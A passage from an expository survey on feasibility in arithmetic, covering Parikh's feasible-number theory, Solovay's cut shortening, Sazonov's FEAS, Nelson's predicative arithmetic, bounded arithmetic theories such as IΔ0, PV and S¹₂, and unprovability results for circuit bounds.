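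Carbone states precisely what "short enough" means, using three quantities. Let k be the number of times the proof uses an axiom A(t) → ∃x A(x) with F in A, r the number of quantifiers in those formulas A, and n the number of uses of certain axioms about F. The bound starts with a stack of k(k + 1)/2 twos with r as the top exponent, whose value is multiplied by n. The theorem applies if θ is larger than the tower function at the result. For k = 2, r = 1 and n = 10, the stack has three twos and its value is 16, so θ must exceed the tower function at 160. If F is closed only under successor, Parikh's bound for the same proof is just 160.

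The idea behind the theorem is easiest to see with successor alone. Suppose a proof has no quantified statements about F and uses F(a) → F(a + 1) for only 1,000 particular numbers a, while θ is a million. Then some number c between 1 and a million is not equal to a + 1 for any of these a. If we replace F(x) with x < c throughout, every axiom about F that the proof uses becomes a true statement of arithmetic, so the result is an ordinary proof of the same conclusion. For proofs with quantified statements about F, Parikh first eliminated the quantifiers by a method of David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann, which can turn one general statement into a huge number of particular ones. This is why θ has to be so large.

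Albert Dragalin later proved a similar theorem by eliminating Gentzen's cut rule. His bound is much larger than Parikh's and depends on the total number of lines, including purely arithmetical ones that do not affect Parikh's. Even for a single line, θ must exceed the tower function evaluated at a stack of exponents made of 39 fours with 39 on top.

### Shortening a cut

There are much faster ways to the contradiction than counting up to θ. They depend on cuts, properties that provably hold of 0 and pass from each number to the next. (The cut rule is unrelated.) Robert Solovay and Edward Nelson found that any cut yields a smaller one that is closed under more operations. Buss (2004), in *Ed Nelson's Work on Logic and Foundations*, gives the construction in three formulas. Applied to a cut F that need not be closed under addition or multiplication, they are:

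φ₁(x): ∀y(y ≤ x → F(y))

φ₂(x): ∀y(φ₁(y) → φ₁(y + x))

φ₃(x): ∀y(φ₂(y) → φ₂(y × x))

φ₁ holds of x if every number up to x is feasible. φ₂ holds of x if adding x to any number that satisfies φ₁ gives another number that satisfies φ₁. Suppose φ₂ holds of a and b, and φ₁ holds of y. Then φ₁ holds of y + a, and so of (y + a) + b, which equals y + (a + b). Therefore φ₂ holds of a + b. The same argument with products shows that φ₃ is closed under multiplication. Each property implies the one before it, which follows from taking y = 0 in φ₂ and y = 1 in φ₃.

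This already gives a short contradiction when the bound is 10¹². Since φ₂ holds of 1 and is closed under addition, it holds of 2, 4, 8 and so on. After forty doublings it holds of 2⁴⁰, which is more than 10¹², so 10¹² is feasible. Reaching 10¹² by counting would have taken a trillion steps instead of forty.

The next step is to exponentials. Carbone presents Solovay's construction, which starts from a property F₀ = F that is closed under multiplication and defines

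Fᵢ(x): ∀z(Fᵢ₋₁(z) → Fᵢ₋₁(zˣ)).

If F₁ holds of x, then 2ˣ is feasible, because 2 is feasible. Each Fᵢ is again closed under multiplication, since (zˣ)ʸ = zˣʸ. Each Fᵢ also holds of 2, because z² is z × z and the previous property is closed under multiplication. The proof with four levels runs as follows.

1. F₄(2).
2. F₃(4), from line 1 with z = 2, since F₃(2) holds and 2² = 4.
3. F₂(16), from line 2 in the same way, since 2⁴ = 16.
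4. F₁(65,536), since 2¹⁶ = 65,536.
5. F(2⁶⁵⁵³⁶), where 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ is the value of the tower function at 5.

In general, n levels reach the value of the tower function at n + 1. Four levels save little, because repeated squaring gets from 2 to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ in only 16 multiplications. But reaching the six-level value by squaring would take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ multiplications.

The formulas become more complex at every level because the definition of Fᵢ contains Fᵢ₋₁ twice and adds a quantifier. Written out in full, F₁₀ contains F 1,024 times, and F₁₀₀₀ contains it 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times. We cannot avoid this by using the same method to find one property closed under exponentiation. *Exponentiation goes wrong first*, which presents Nelson's argument, explains that the method fails because exponentiation is not associative. For example, (2²)³ is 64, but 2 to the power 2³ is 256.

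### Cycles in short proofs

Carbone asked what a proof must look like to reach such numbers quickly. She used Buss's logical flow graphs, which trace each occurrence of a formula through a proof. A cycle in the graph is a path from an occurrence back to itself.

Her first example proves the lemma ∀x(F(x) → F(x²)) using a single multiplication. Applying the lemma to x and then to x² gives F(x) → F(x⁴). This also holds for every x, so applying it twice gives F(x) → F(x¹⁶). After n rounds, the proof shows in at most 10n + 7 lines that 2 to the power 2ᵏ is feasible, where k = 2ⁿ. Two rounds take 27 lines and reach 65,536. Ten rounds take at most 107 lines and reach 2 to the power 2¹⁰²⁴. The graph has 2n cycles because the path for F repeatedly returns to the one multiplication with larger numbers. Removing the cycles in this example makes the number of lines grow like 2ⁿ.

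Carbone proved that, for some constant c, a proof that m is feasible must contain a cycle if it has at most c × log log m lines. In a proof without cycles, one can replace each statement F(t) by t ≤ u, where u is an explicit term, and work out the terms u one after another. The number of symbols in the resulting term is at most exponential in the number of lines, and a term built with addition and multiplication needs at least about log m symbols to reach m. In a cyclic proof, the substitution would feed back into itself.

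Solovay's tower construction is her second example. It takes on the order of n lines if the logical axiom "A implies A" allows any formula A, and on the order of 2ⁿ lines if A must be atomic. Carbone concludes that Parikh's bound is optimal, meaning that no fixed number of iterated exponentials could replace it. However, the construction falls short of the bound, because it produces a tower of height about n, while Parikh's bound is a tower whose height can be of tower size. She leaves open whether Dragalin's bound is optimal.

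Carbone also found that the false axiom ¬F(θ) can shorten proofs of truths. Let p be a large number that is quick to prove feasible, and suppose θ < p. Then θ is feasible, which contradicts the axiom, so θ is at least p. If θ is large enough for Parikh's or Dragalin's theorem to apply, this conclusion is true and PA proves it, but the short argument doesn't use how θ is built or show how PA proves the conclusion. Carbone suggests that Parikh's inconsistent theory may therefore have some speedup over PA.

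### Sazonov's restriction on logic

Vladimir Sazonov considers the size of θ a defect. The tower function at 1,000 is surely not feasible, but Parikh's theory cannot take this as an axiom, because an argument like Solovay's proves the opposite. Sazonov examines Vladimir Orevkov's version, in which a formula of 13,003 symbols expresses that this tower number exists. The proof fits on a quarter of a page, but it abbreviates a formula that is more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols long when written out. Nobody can write the strictly formal proof, so whether the theorem has a feasible proof depends on which abbreviations we allow.

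Sazonov therefore changed the logic. He allows only normal proofs, in which no step introduces a logical connective or quantifier that a later step removes. This rules out, for example, proving A → B by assuming A and then using the result in modus ponens. Terms must also be short enough to write. His theory FEAS has 0, 1, addition, comparison and a logarithm rounded down, together with basic truths about them and the axiom

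∀y(log₂ log₂ y < 10),

which means that every number is below 2¹⁰²⁴.

A normal proof of a contradiction in FEAS would need a term of more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. Such a proof uses only axiom instances whose terms already occur in it. The value of a term in this language never exceeds its number of symbols, so if all the terms are short, all those instances are true.

FEAS also gives a formal version of the heap paradox. A number x is called a middle number if x ≤ log₂ y for some nonzero y. FEAS proves that 0 is a middle number, that x + 1 is one whenever x is, and that 1,024 is not. Applying modus ponens 1,024 times would give a contradiction, but the resulting proof would not be normal. Even a normal proof that 50 is a middle number would need a term of about 2⁵⁰ (a quadrillion) symbols.

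The restriction has serious drawbacks. FEAS proves both "x + 1 is a middle number whenever x is" and its negation. Sazonov counts a theory as contradictory only if it proves everything, which FEAS does not. Still, a mathematician working in FEAS may prove A and A → B without being entitled to conclude B. Sazonov thought the restriction seemed too strong and also proposed a looser one that prevents only the abbreviation of terms.

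### Nelson's predicative arithmetic

Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, objected to induction itself. A number is usually understood as anything that has every property that holds of 0 and, whenever it holds of n, also holds of n + 1. But the formula defining such a property may contain "for all numbers", so the definition of number presupposes the collection it is meant to define. Logicians call such a definition impredicative.

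His *Predicative Arithmetic* (1986) starts from Robinson arithmetic (Q), which has basic axioms for successor, addition and multiplication but no induction. Q cannot prove that 0 + x = x for all x. It does prove that the equation holds for 0, and that if it holds for x, it holds for Sx, so the equation defines a cut. This cut can be shortened to one that is closed under addition and multiplication. If we consider only the numbers in the shorter cut, the axioms of Q still hold, and so does ∀x(0 + x = x). So if adding this law to Q led to a contradiction, Q itself would be inconsistent.

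Nelson called a theory predicative if Q can interpret it in this way. Buss reports that a surprising amount of mathematics is predicative, including the standard theorems on integration. The claim that 2ˣ exists for every x is not, and neither is the consistency of Q. Buss also raises the objection that the quantifiers in φ₂ and φ₃ range over all the numbers of Q, so using them seems to mean accepting an infinite totality from the start.

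Nelson did not deny that particular large numbers exist. In a posthumous paper (Nelson 2015), he points out that 2⁶ exists because we can write it in eleven symbols, using successor notation and an arrow for exponentiation. He objected to the belief that every such expression reduces to a numeral. He considered the argument for this belief circular because, in general, only expressions of the same kind can state how many steps the reduction takes.

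In September 2011 Nelson announced a proof that PA is inconsistent. The comments on *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic* (Baez 2011) record what happened next. Nelson's outline relied on a theorem of Gregory Chaitin. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x. For each consistent theory of arithmetic there is a number ℓ such that the theory never proves K(x) > ℓ for any particular x. If it did, a program shorter than ℓ could search the theory's proofs, find one of K(x) > ℓ and output x. Nelson wanted to apply this theorem to proofs of limited logical complexity, because a weak theory can rule out contradictions among them.

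Terence Tao objected that the search program would fail whether or not it limited the complexity of the proofs it accepted. If it accepts only proofs up to a given complexity, it has to contain that limit, and the argument uses so many different limits that some cannot fit into a program of length ℓ. If it accepts all proofs, it may find one that is more complex than the limit, and then a contradiction follows only if the whole theory is consistent, which the theory cannot prove. Nelson first replied that he was working in one fixed theory. On 1 October, in *inconsistency of P* (2011), he called the error "irreparable", thanked Tao and Daniel Tausk, who had found it independently, and withdrew the claim. He soon resumed work on the problem, but nobody has found a contradiction in PA.

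### Is strict finitism coherent?

Michael Dummett gave the best-known argument against strict finitism in *Wang's Paradox* (1975). A strict finitist needs a collection of numbers that has no last member but stays below some ordinary number. Dummett argued that only vague predicates such as "small" or "feasible" could describe such a collection, and that the rules for using these predicates are inconsistent, as the heap paradox shows. He concluded that strict finitism is incoherent.

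This conclusion mattered to Dummett's defence of intuitionism, the view that mathematical objects and truths depend on constructions possible in principle. He argued for intuitionism on the ground that meaning depends on what we can verify. In *Feasible constructivism*, Gorbow and Linnebo (2026) describe the worry that this argument proves too much, since we can verify much less in practice than in principle.

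A strict finitist can reply that the derivation of the contradiction is too long to carry out, so by strict finitist standards it is not a proof. Ofra Magidor has also challenged Dummett's argument. Montessori (2018), in *On the Coherence of Strict Finitism*, finds that some of her objections fail but concludes that Dummett cannot logically prove strict finitism incoherent. The reply about length is weaker for anyone who keeps ordinary logic, because shortened cuts refute a bound of 10¹² after forty doublings. A strict finitist must either accept Parikh's enormous bounds or, like Sazonov, give up the free use of lemmas.

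In *Strict Finitism, Feasibility, and the Sorites* (2018), Walter Dean responds by keeping classical logic and arguing for interpreting vague predicates in nonstandard models of weak arithmetic. In such a model, a predicate can hold of 0, pass from each number to the next and still fail for some larger element. Carbone notes that PA with F becomes consistent if "some number is not feasible" replaces ¬F(θ), because F can then mean "standard". But every particular number, including 10¹², is standard and therefore feasible on this reading, so it makes it consistent to claim that some limit exists, but not to name one.

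Gorbow and Linnebo's feasibilism counts a construction as possible in practice if the work it takes is at most polynomial in the size of the input, so no single number has to be the first infeasible one. Sazonov had already pointed out that such an approach leaves out problems of a fixed size. In chess with two moves per turn, for example, White has a strategy that never loses, since otherwise Black would have a winning strategy, which White could take over by moving a knight out and back. This argument does not give a usable strategy. Polynomial time describes how the work grows with the size of the board, so it does not determine whether anyone could find a strategy for the ordinary board of 64 squares.

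## From 1971: bounded arithmetic and polynomial-time reasoning

In his 1971 paper, Parikh proposed the feasibility predicate and also proposed weakening induction until the theory can no longer prove that very large numbers exist. The second proposal began bounded arithmetic, the study of theories whose theorems match what a computer can do within a given time limit. For polynomial time, the match is exact in one important sense. Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem still hold for the polynomial-time theories, although many ordinary theorems seem to be unprovable in them.

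### Bounded formulas and IΔ0

A quantifier is bounded if it covers only the numbers up to the value of some term. The formula ∃y ≤ t φ(y) is short for ∃y(y ≤ t ∧ φ(y)), and ∀y ≤ t φ(y) is short for ∀y(y ≤ t → φ(y)). A bounded formula has no other quantifiers. For example, this bounded formula expresses that x is prime:

x > 1 ∧ ∀y ≤ x ∀z ≤ x (y × z = x → y = 1 ∨ z = 1)

A finite search decides whether a particular number satisfies it. For 91, it is enough to try all pairs of numbers up to 91.

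Parikh's theory, now called IΔ0, has basic axioms for addition and multiplication, like those of Robinson arithmetic, and the induction scheme for bounded formulas only. PA proves that 2ˣ exists for every x by induction on the formula "some y equals 2ˣ". The number 2⁰ exists, and if 2ˣ exists, so does 2ˣ + 2ˣ. This argument fails in IΔ0 because no term built from + and × bounds y, and Parikh proved that IΔ0 cannot prove by any other argument that 2ˣ exists for every x.

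**Parikh's theorem.** Let A(x, y) be a bounded formula. If IΔ0 ⊢ ∀x ∃y A(x, y), then there is a polynomial p such that IΔ0 ⊢ ∀x ∃y ≤ p(x) A(x, y).

Parikh analysed proofs, but a later argument with nonstandard models is shorter.

1. Suppose IΔ0 proves ∀x ∃y A(x, y) but does not prove it with any polynomial bound on y.
2. Add a new constant c and, for each polynomial p, an axiom stating that no y ≤ p(c) satisfies A(c, y). A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms. IΔ0 would then prove ∀x ∃y A(x, y) with the sum of the corresponding polynomials as a bound, contrary to step 1. So the extended theory is consistent and has a model M.
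3. Let I be the part of M that contains every element less than or equal to p(c) for some polynomial p. Sums and products of elements of I are again in I.
4. A bounded formula about elements of I has the same truth value in I as in M, because its quantifiers cover only elements that are already in I.
5. I satisfies the axioms of IΔ0. Induction up to an element a of I involves only elements up to a, and M satisfies bounded induction.
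6. So I contains some y with A(c, y). This y is at most p(c) for some polynomial p, and by step 4, A(c, y) holds in M too. This contradicts the axiom for p.

*Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) uses the theorem to conclude that Parikh's restriction is more than a syntactic rule, since every existence proof in IΔ0 comes with a bound.

Some bounded formula expresses y = 2ˣ, although finding one takes work. IΔ0 cannot prove that 2ˣ exists for every x, because then a polynomial would bound 2ˣ, and none does. Even x¹⁰⁰ is smaller than 2ˣ at x = 1,000, where x¹⁰⁰ is 10³⁰⁰ and 2ˣ is about 10³⁰¹.

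This affects ordinary mathematics. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses the product of all the primes up to x, which grows exponentially and has 37 digits when x = 100. IΔ0 therefore cannot use Euclid's argument. Jeff Paris, Alex Wilkie and Alan Woods found a different proof in 1988, but it needs a function that grows faster than any polynomial.

### Cook's theory PV

Stephen Cook started from computation instead. In a 1975 passage that Buss (2019) quotes in *Bounded Arithmetic I*, he objected that constructive mathematicians ask for a method that finds a proof of each instance of a general statement but do not limit the length of these proofs. His theory PV, short for "polynomially verifiable", has a function symbol for every polynomial-time algorithm, and each line of a PV proof is an equation.

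No program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so PV admits a function only if its definition guarantees this. The definitions follow a scheme that Alan Cobham published in 1965. It starts from a few simple functions and allows composing them, as well as recursion on the binary digits of a number as long as the result stays below a function already defined. Li (2025), in *An Introduction to Feasible Mathematics and Bounded Arithmetic for Computer Scientists*, gives this example:

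f(0) = 0, f(2n) = f(n) + 2n, f(2n + 1) = f(n) + 2n + 1

Each step removes one binary digit, so f(13) = 13 + f(6) = 13 + 6 + f(3) = 13 + 6 + 3 + f(1) = 23.

PV's induction follows the same pattern. To prove that f(x) ≤ 2x for all x, we check that f(0) = 0 and then assume f(n) ≤ 2n. Then f(2n) ≤ 2n + 2n = 2 × 2n, and f(2n + 1) ≤ 2n + 2n + 1, which is less than 2(2n + 1). For x = 13, the reasoning passes through 0, 1, 3, 6 and 13. For a number with 1,000 binary digits, it takes 1,000 steps.

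Ordinary induction from n to n + 1 would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps for such a number, but Li shows that PV can justify this induction for any property φ that a polynomial-time algorithm can test. Suppose φ holds of 0 but fails for some n. A binary search tests the number halfway between them, keeps the half where φ changes from true to false, and repeats. If n is a million, at most 20 tests find an m such that φ(m) holds and φ(m + 1) fails. So if φ holds of 0 and always passes from a number to the next, it holds of every number.

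The restriction to testable properties rules out some textbook proofs. The usual correctness proof for Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, for example, uses induction on the claim that the distances found so far are the shortest possible. Testing that claim directly would require comparing exponentially many paths, and testing it with Dijkstra's algorithm would be circular. Li gives a different proof that works in PV.

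### The smash function and S¹₂

Buss's theories, from his 1986 book *Bounded Arithmetic*, return to the language of arithmetic. Write |x| for the number of binary digits of x, so that |1,000,000| = 20. Buss added a function called smash:

x # y = 2 to the power |x| × |y|

A theory needs this function to reason about formulas and proofs, because substituting a term into a formula can multiply their lengths together. If a variable occurs several hundred times in a formula of 1,000 symbols, replacing it with a term of 1,000 symbols gives a formula of several hundred thousand symbols. Multiplying the code numbers of the formula and the term only adds their lengths. If x has 1,000 binary digits, x × x has at most 2,000, whereas x # x has 1,000,001.

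By using # repeatedly, a theory can prove that numbers exist whose length is any given polynomial in |x|. Parikh's argument still applies, so the theory cannot prove this for lengths that grow faster than every polynomial. The number 2ˣ has x + 1 binary digits, which is exponential in |x|, so the new theories do not prove that 2ˣ always exists.

Buss restricted induction further. Here an NP formula is one of the form ∃y ≤ t ψ(x, y), where the quantifiers in ψ range only over numbers up to the *length* of some term. Logicians write Σᵇ₁ for essentially this class. A polynomial-time algorithm can test ψ for given x and y, so the formula defines a problem in NP, with y as the proposed solution. Every problem in NP has such a formula.

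The theory S¹₂ has finitely many basic axioms and, for each NP formula φ, the following induction axiom, which *Quantified propositional calculi and narrow implicit proofs* (2026) writes out in this form:

φ(0) ∧ ∀i < |x| (φ(i) → φ(i + 1)) → φ(|x|)

In S¹₂, induction runs only up to the length of x. The stronger theory T¹₂ allows induction up to x itself, which is exponentially further. Allowing more alternations of bounded quantifiers gives S²₂, T²₂ and so on, each at least as strong as the previous one.

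S¹₂ is weak enough to be predicative in Nelson's sense, because Robinson arithmetic has a cut on which all the axioms of S¹₂ hold.

### Buss's witnessing theorem

**Buss's theorem.** Let A(x, y) be an NP formula. If S¹₂ ⊢ ∀x ∃y A(x, y), then there is a polynomial-time function f such that A(n, f(n)) is true for every n.

Conversely, every polynomial-time function can be defined by an NP formula that S¹₂ proves gives each x exactly one value. The formula states that some number codes a complete run of the algorithm on x. S¹₂ proves by length induction that the run can always continue to the next step, and # provides numbers long enough to code it. So the functions S¹₂ can define by NP formulas are exactly the polynomial-time functions.

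To extract an algorithm from a proof, Buss first used a version of Gentzen's cut elimination to turn the proof into one that contains only NP formulas and simpler ones. In Gentzen's calculus, each line has the form "if A₁, …, Aₘ all hold, then at least one of B₁, …, Bₙ holds". Buss showed, line by line, that a polynomial-time algorithm can turn witnesses for the A's into a witness for one of the B's. A witness for ∃y ≤ t ψ(y) is a value of y, at most t, for which ψ(y) is true.

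Most rules are easy. If the proof uses a lemma, one algorithm finds a witness for the lemma and passes it to the next. Induction is harder. Its premise provides an algorithm that turns a witness for φ(i) into a witness for φ(i + 1), and running it |x| times gives a witness for φ(|x|). Every witness has to stay below the bound t, which keeps the numbers from growing too large. For an x of 1,000 binary digits, this takes 1,000 rounds, whereas the induction of T¹₂ could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

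The theorem that every number above 1 has a prime factor shows what this means in practice. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time test for whether a number is prime. Let P(y) express that the test accepts y, and suppose

S¹₂ ⊢ ∀x > 1 ∃y ≤ x (P(y) ∧ y divides x).

If S¹₂ proves that every number above 1 has a prime factor, with primality expressed by a Σᵇ₁ formula, then by Buss's theorem some polynomial-time function finds such a factor. Given 1,001, it might return 7. Dividing leaves 143, for which it might return 11, leaving the prime 13. A number with 2,048 binary digits has at most 2,047 prime factors, so repeating the process factors it completely in polynomial time. This would break the widely used RSA encryption scheme, which relies on factoring being hard. So if factoring has no polynomial-time algorithm, S¹₂ does not prove that every number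 above 1 has a prime factor when primality is expressed this way.

The usual proof takes the least divisor of x above 1. Finding it by binary search would require answering questions like "Does x have a divisor between 2 and y?", which is in NP. T¹₂ allows induction on formulas expressing such questions and does prove that a least divisor exists. The primality test raises the same difficulty. If S¹₂ proved that every number the test rejects is a product of two smaller numbers, Buss's theorem would again give a factoring algorithm.

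Li's example is the pigeonhole principle, by which a function from n-digit binary strings to strings of n − 1 digits must give two strings the same value. A proof of this in PV would yield a fast way to find two such strings. Cryptographers rely on hash functions for which they believe no fast way exists. Both examples are conditional, because nobody has proved that either problem is hard.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem in weak theories

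Buss proved in 1986 that S¹₂ does not prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem also holds for S¹₂, because its ten-step proof uses only the diagonal lemma and the derivability conditions D1 to D3, all of which S¹₂ satisfies. D3, the most demanding condition, requires S¹₂ to prove that for any proof of φ with n symbols, there is a second proof that verifies the first. The second proof may need n² or n³ symbols, but its length is polynomial in n, so # guarantees that a number coding it exists.

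IΔ0 lacks #, so the usual argument for D3 fails. IΔ0 can prove that for every number with n digits there is a number with 2n or 10n digits, but it can't prove that there is always one with n² digits.

A. Bezboruah and J. C. Shepherdson proved in 1976 that Gödel's second theorem holds even for Robinson arithmetic (Q), which has no induction and satisfies few of the usual conditions. An argument with cuts reduces this case to the theorem for extensions of S¹₂.

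1. Suppose Q proves that Q is consistent.
2. Q has a cut on which the axioms of S¹₂ hold. If no number codes a contradiction in Q, no number in the cut does. So the theory U, which is S¹₂ plus the axiom "Q is consistent", also holds on the cut.
3. Restricting the quantifiers to the cut turns a proof in U into a proof in Q that is only polynomially longer. S¹₂ can therefore prove that if Q is consistent, so is U.
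4. U has the consistency of Q as an axiom, so U proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second theorem, U is inconsistent. By step 3, so is Q.

Applying the same argument to Q + ¬φ gives Löb's theorem for Q. So the theorem can hold for theories in which its standard proof does not work.

The choice of provability formula still matters. *Enayat Theories* (2019) constructs an unusual one over S¹₂ for which Gödel sentences have their familiar properties, but φ does not follow from □φ → φ in the usual way. Weak theories also separate consistency from cut-free consistency. As Pudlák explains, bounded arithmetic cannot prove that the cut rule can be eliminated, because it cannot prove that the much longer cut-free proofs exist. So a proof that no cut-free derivation ends in a contradiction need not rule out a contradiction derived with lemmas.

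In all these results, □φ still means that φ has a proof, with no limit on its length. The theories restrict only the reasoning about proofs.

### The provability logic of bounded arithmetic

One can also ask which general laws □ obeys. In PA, these include D2 and the formal version of Löb's theorem, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. The logic GL adds these two axioms to ordinary propositional logic, along with the rule that if φ is a theorem, so is □φ. As Saitou and Noguchi recount, Solovay proved in 1976 that GL is complete for PA's provability formula, meaning that every law PA can prove for all its sentences follows from GL.

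Alessandro Berarducci and Rineke Verbrugge (1993), in *On the Provability Logic of Bounded Arithmetic*, asked whether IΔ0 with # added has provability laws that PA lacks. All the laws of GL hold in this theory, since the derivability conditions do. They ruled out many candidates for additional laws but did not determine the logic exactly.

Solovay's proof runs into difficulty in bounded arithmetic. For each formula that GL does not prove, he built arithmetical sentences that make it fail. The construction needs the theory to prove that whenever no text up to a certain size proves a given sentence, this fact is itself provable. PA can check all the texts, but bounded arithmetic cannot because there are exponentially many, so it would need a short proof that none of them works. Verbrugge showed that if bounded arithmetic could prove in general that such facts are provable, NP would equal coNP,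 the class of problems for which a "no" answer has a short, checkable proof. Most complexity theorists believe that these classes differ.

### Willard's self-verifying theories

From 1993 on, Dan Willard constructed consistent theories that prove their own consistency. Using the diagonal lemma, he added an axiom stating that no contradiction follows from the theory's axioms, including the new axiom itself. Adding such an axiom to S¹₂ or PA would make the theory inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem. Willard's theories avoid this by treating multiplication as a relation between three numbers, x × y = z, and not proving that such a z exists for every x and y.

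Willard explains the difference by comparing two sequences that start at 2. Doubling ten times gives 2,048, which has 12 binary digits, while squaring ten times gives 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 1,025. With multiplication, a proof can therefore establish the existence of a number whose numeral is exponentially longer than the proof, whereas with addition alone the two lengths stay roughly proportional. Gödel's argument depends on the faster growth to get from a proof to the larger code numbers of proofs about it.

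Though weak in some respects, these theories can prove every theorem of PA of the form "all numbers have property φ", where φ is bounded and written in a suitable language with subtraction and division instead of growing functions. Löb's theorem fails for them, since they prove □⊥ → ⊥ but not ⊥.

But the exception is narrow. When a theory of this kind proves that every two numbers have a sum, it proves its own consistency only for semantic tableaux, a proof method without the cut rule. Willard's *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) shows that the exception disappears if every sentence of the form A ∨ ¬A is a logical axiom, because proofs can then use lemmas again. To avoid Gödel's second theorem, a reasoner would have to give up either the free use of lemmas or even more of ordinary arithmetic. Since the consistency statement is an axiom, proving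 it gives no new reason to believe it.

### What bounded arithmetic cannot prove about complexity

Complexity theorists try to prove lower bounds, which state that no small circuit solves a certain problem. A Boolean circuit is a network of *and*, *or* and *not* gates for inputs of a fixed length n, and its size is the number of gates. A proof that some problem in NP has no circuits of polynomial size would show that P ≠ NP. Because such proofs are hard to find, logicians have asked whether weak theories can prove lower bounds at all.

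PV can prove some lower bounds on formula size, including a version of a 1961 theorem of Bella Subbotovskaya. The theorem states that any formula which determines whether the number of 1s among n bits is odd must contain at least about n^1.5 variable occurrences. By the witnessing argument, PV's proof yields a polynomial-time "refuter", an algorithm that takes a formula that is too small and finds an input on which the formula gives the wrong answer.

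Other textbook results seem to be beyond PV. A single-tape Turing machine needs on the order of n² steps to recognise palindromes of length n. Li thinks this bound is unlikely to be provable in PV, because it requires a form of the pigeonhole principle.

Upper bounds have been easier to analyse. From here on, PV means the version with quantifiers, usually called PV₁. Jan Krajíček and Igor Oliveira proved in 2017 that for every fixed k there is a problem in P for which PV does not prove that circuits of size about nᵏ exist. This result needs no unproved assumption. A later proof by Marco Carmosino and colleagues describes it as a game between a student and a teacher:

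1. Suppose PV proves that the circuits exist. A witnessing theorem then supplies a polynomial-time student and a fixed number of rounds.
2. In each round the student proposes a circuit. If it is wrong, an all-powerful teacher supplies an input on which it fails.
3. The student must find a correct circuit by the last round, whichever inputs the teacher chooses.
4. For each k, some problem in P defeats every such student, so PV has no such proof.

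*Parallelism and Adaptivity in Student-Teacher Witnessing* (2026) extends the unprovability of circuit upper bounds to a theory stronger than PV. These results show only that the absence of small circuits is consistent with the theory, not that small circuits do not exist.

In 2021, Ján Pich and Rahul Santhanam showed unconditionally that PV cannot prove a certain circuit lower bound, and Jiatu Li and Oliveira strengthened the result in 2023. The lower bound compares two kinds of circuits that can use guesses. Roughly, it states that some polynomial-size circuits of one kind disagree with every circuit of the other kind of size up to 2^(n^δ), for a small δ, on at least a 1/n fraction of inputs.

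The proof shows that a PV proof of a lower bound would be constructive enough to yield an upper bound that contradicts that lower bound. A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose an NP problem L has a refuter, which takes any circuit from a certain class that is too small to solve L and finds an input on which the circuit is wrong. Let x be an input to some other NP problem L′.

1. Build a circuit D for much shorter inputs that ignores its input and always gives the *wrong* answer to whether x is in L′. The class of circuits has to allow this, although nobody yet knows the answer.
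2. Run the refuter on D. It returns a short string w for which D gives the wrong answer about L.
3. Since D is wrong about w and also wrong about x, the answer for w in L is the same as the answer for x in L′.
4. Solve L for w by exhaustive search, which is affordable because w is short.

The lower bound for L has become a faster algorithm for every problem in NP.

The sentence in the 2021 and 2023 results is much stronger than the lower bounds complexity theorists most want. *On the Unprovability of Circuit Size Bounds in Intuitionistic S¹₂* (2024) points out that it concerns errors on many inputs instead of at least one, and circuits of nearly exponential size instead of polynomial size. Lijie Chen, Li and Oliveira got closer to the usual questions by removing the law A ∨ ¬A from S¹₂, which weakens the logic and makes proofs more constructive. For some fixed k, the resulting theory does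 not prove that deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable, an NP-complete problem, requires circuits of size nᵏ. These are again circuits that can use guesses.

Results for stronger theories are harder to get. The theory APC₁ adds a weak pigeonhole principle to PV to support reasoning about randomised algorithms. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) identifies this principle as the main obstacle to extending the unprovability results for PV to APC₁. One result holds even for PA, but it concerns lower bounds on proofs instead of circuits. *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) shows that PA cannot prove all true lower bounds on proof length in Resolution, a simple proof system for propositional logic.

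Complexity theorists can use axioms far stronger than those of PV, so unprovability in PV does not explain why they have failed to prove lower bounds. A long failure is also weak evidence of unprovability, as recent progress shows. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the permanent, a relative of the determinant, has no polynomial-size circuits built from addition and multiplication. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) examines how much of this kind of mathematics weak theories can prove.

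P versus NP was still open in late November 2026. A weaker goal is to show that PV does not prove P = NP. This would mean that either P ≠ NP, or P = NP but no proof using only polynomial-time concepts can establish it. Witnessing theorems alone are unlikely to be enough, because they usually remain valid when every true statement of the form "for all x, φ(x)", with φ testable in polynomial time, is added as an axiom. For any given polynomial-time algorithm, the claim that it solves an NP-complete problem can be put in this form. So an argument from witnessing alone would show that all such claims are false, which would prove P ≠ NP.

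The other route uses propositional logic. Cook showed that if PV proved P = NP, every propositional tautology would have a polynomial-length proof in a particular system. Finding a family of tautologies without such proofs would therefore show that PV does not prove P = NP. According to *Efficient adversaries* (2026), any substantial strengthening of the known unprovability results for circuit lower bounds will probably require new lower bounds on propositional proofs.

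## 1979 to 1987: how long a proof of finite consistency must be

By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency. The finite consistency statement Con_PA(n) is the weaker sentence ¬□_n ⊥, which means that PA has no proof of at most n symbols that ends in a contradiction. PA proves Con_PA(n) for each particular n by the finite search described earlier. Freund and Pakhomov note in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) that even a very weak theory can carry out this search, but that the number of texts to check is exponential in n.

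In an unpublished 1979 manuscript, Harvey Friedman proved that every PA proof of Con_PA(n) has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. He asked whether a polynomial number of symbols is enough. Pudlák proved in a 1986 paper that it is, though he later remarked in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) that, by analogy with Gödel's theorem, it would be natural to expect the opposite.

### Friedman's lower bound

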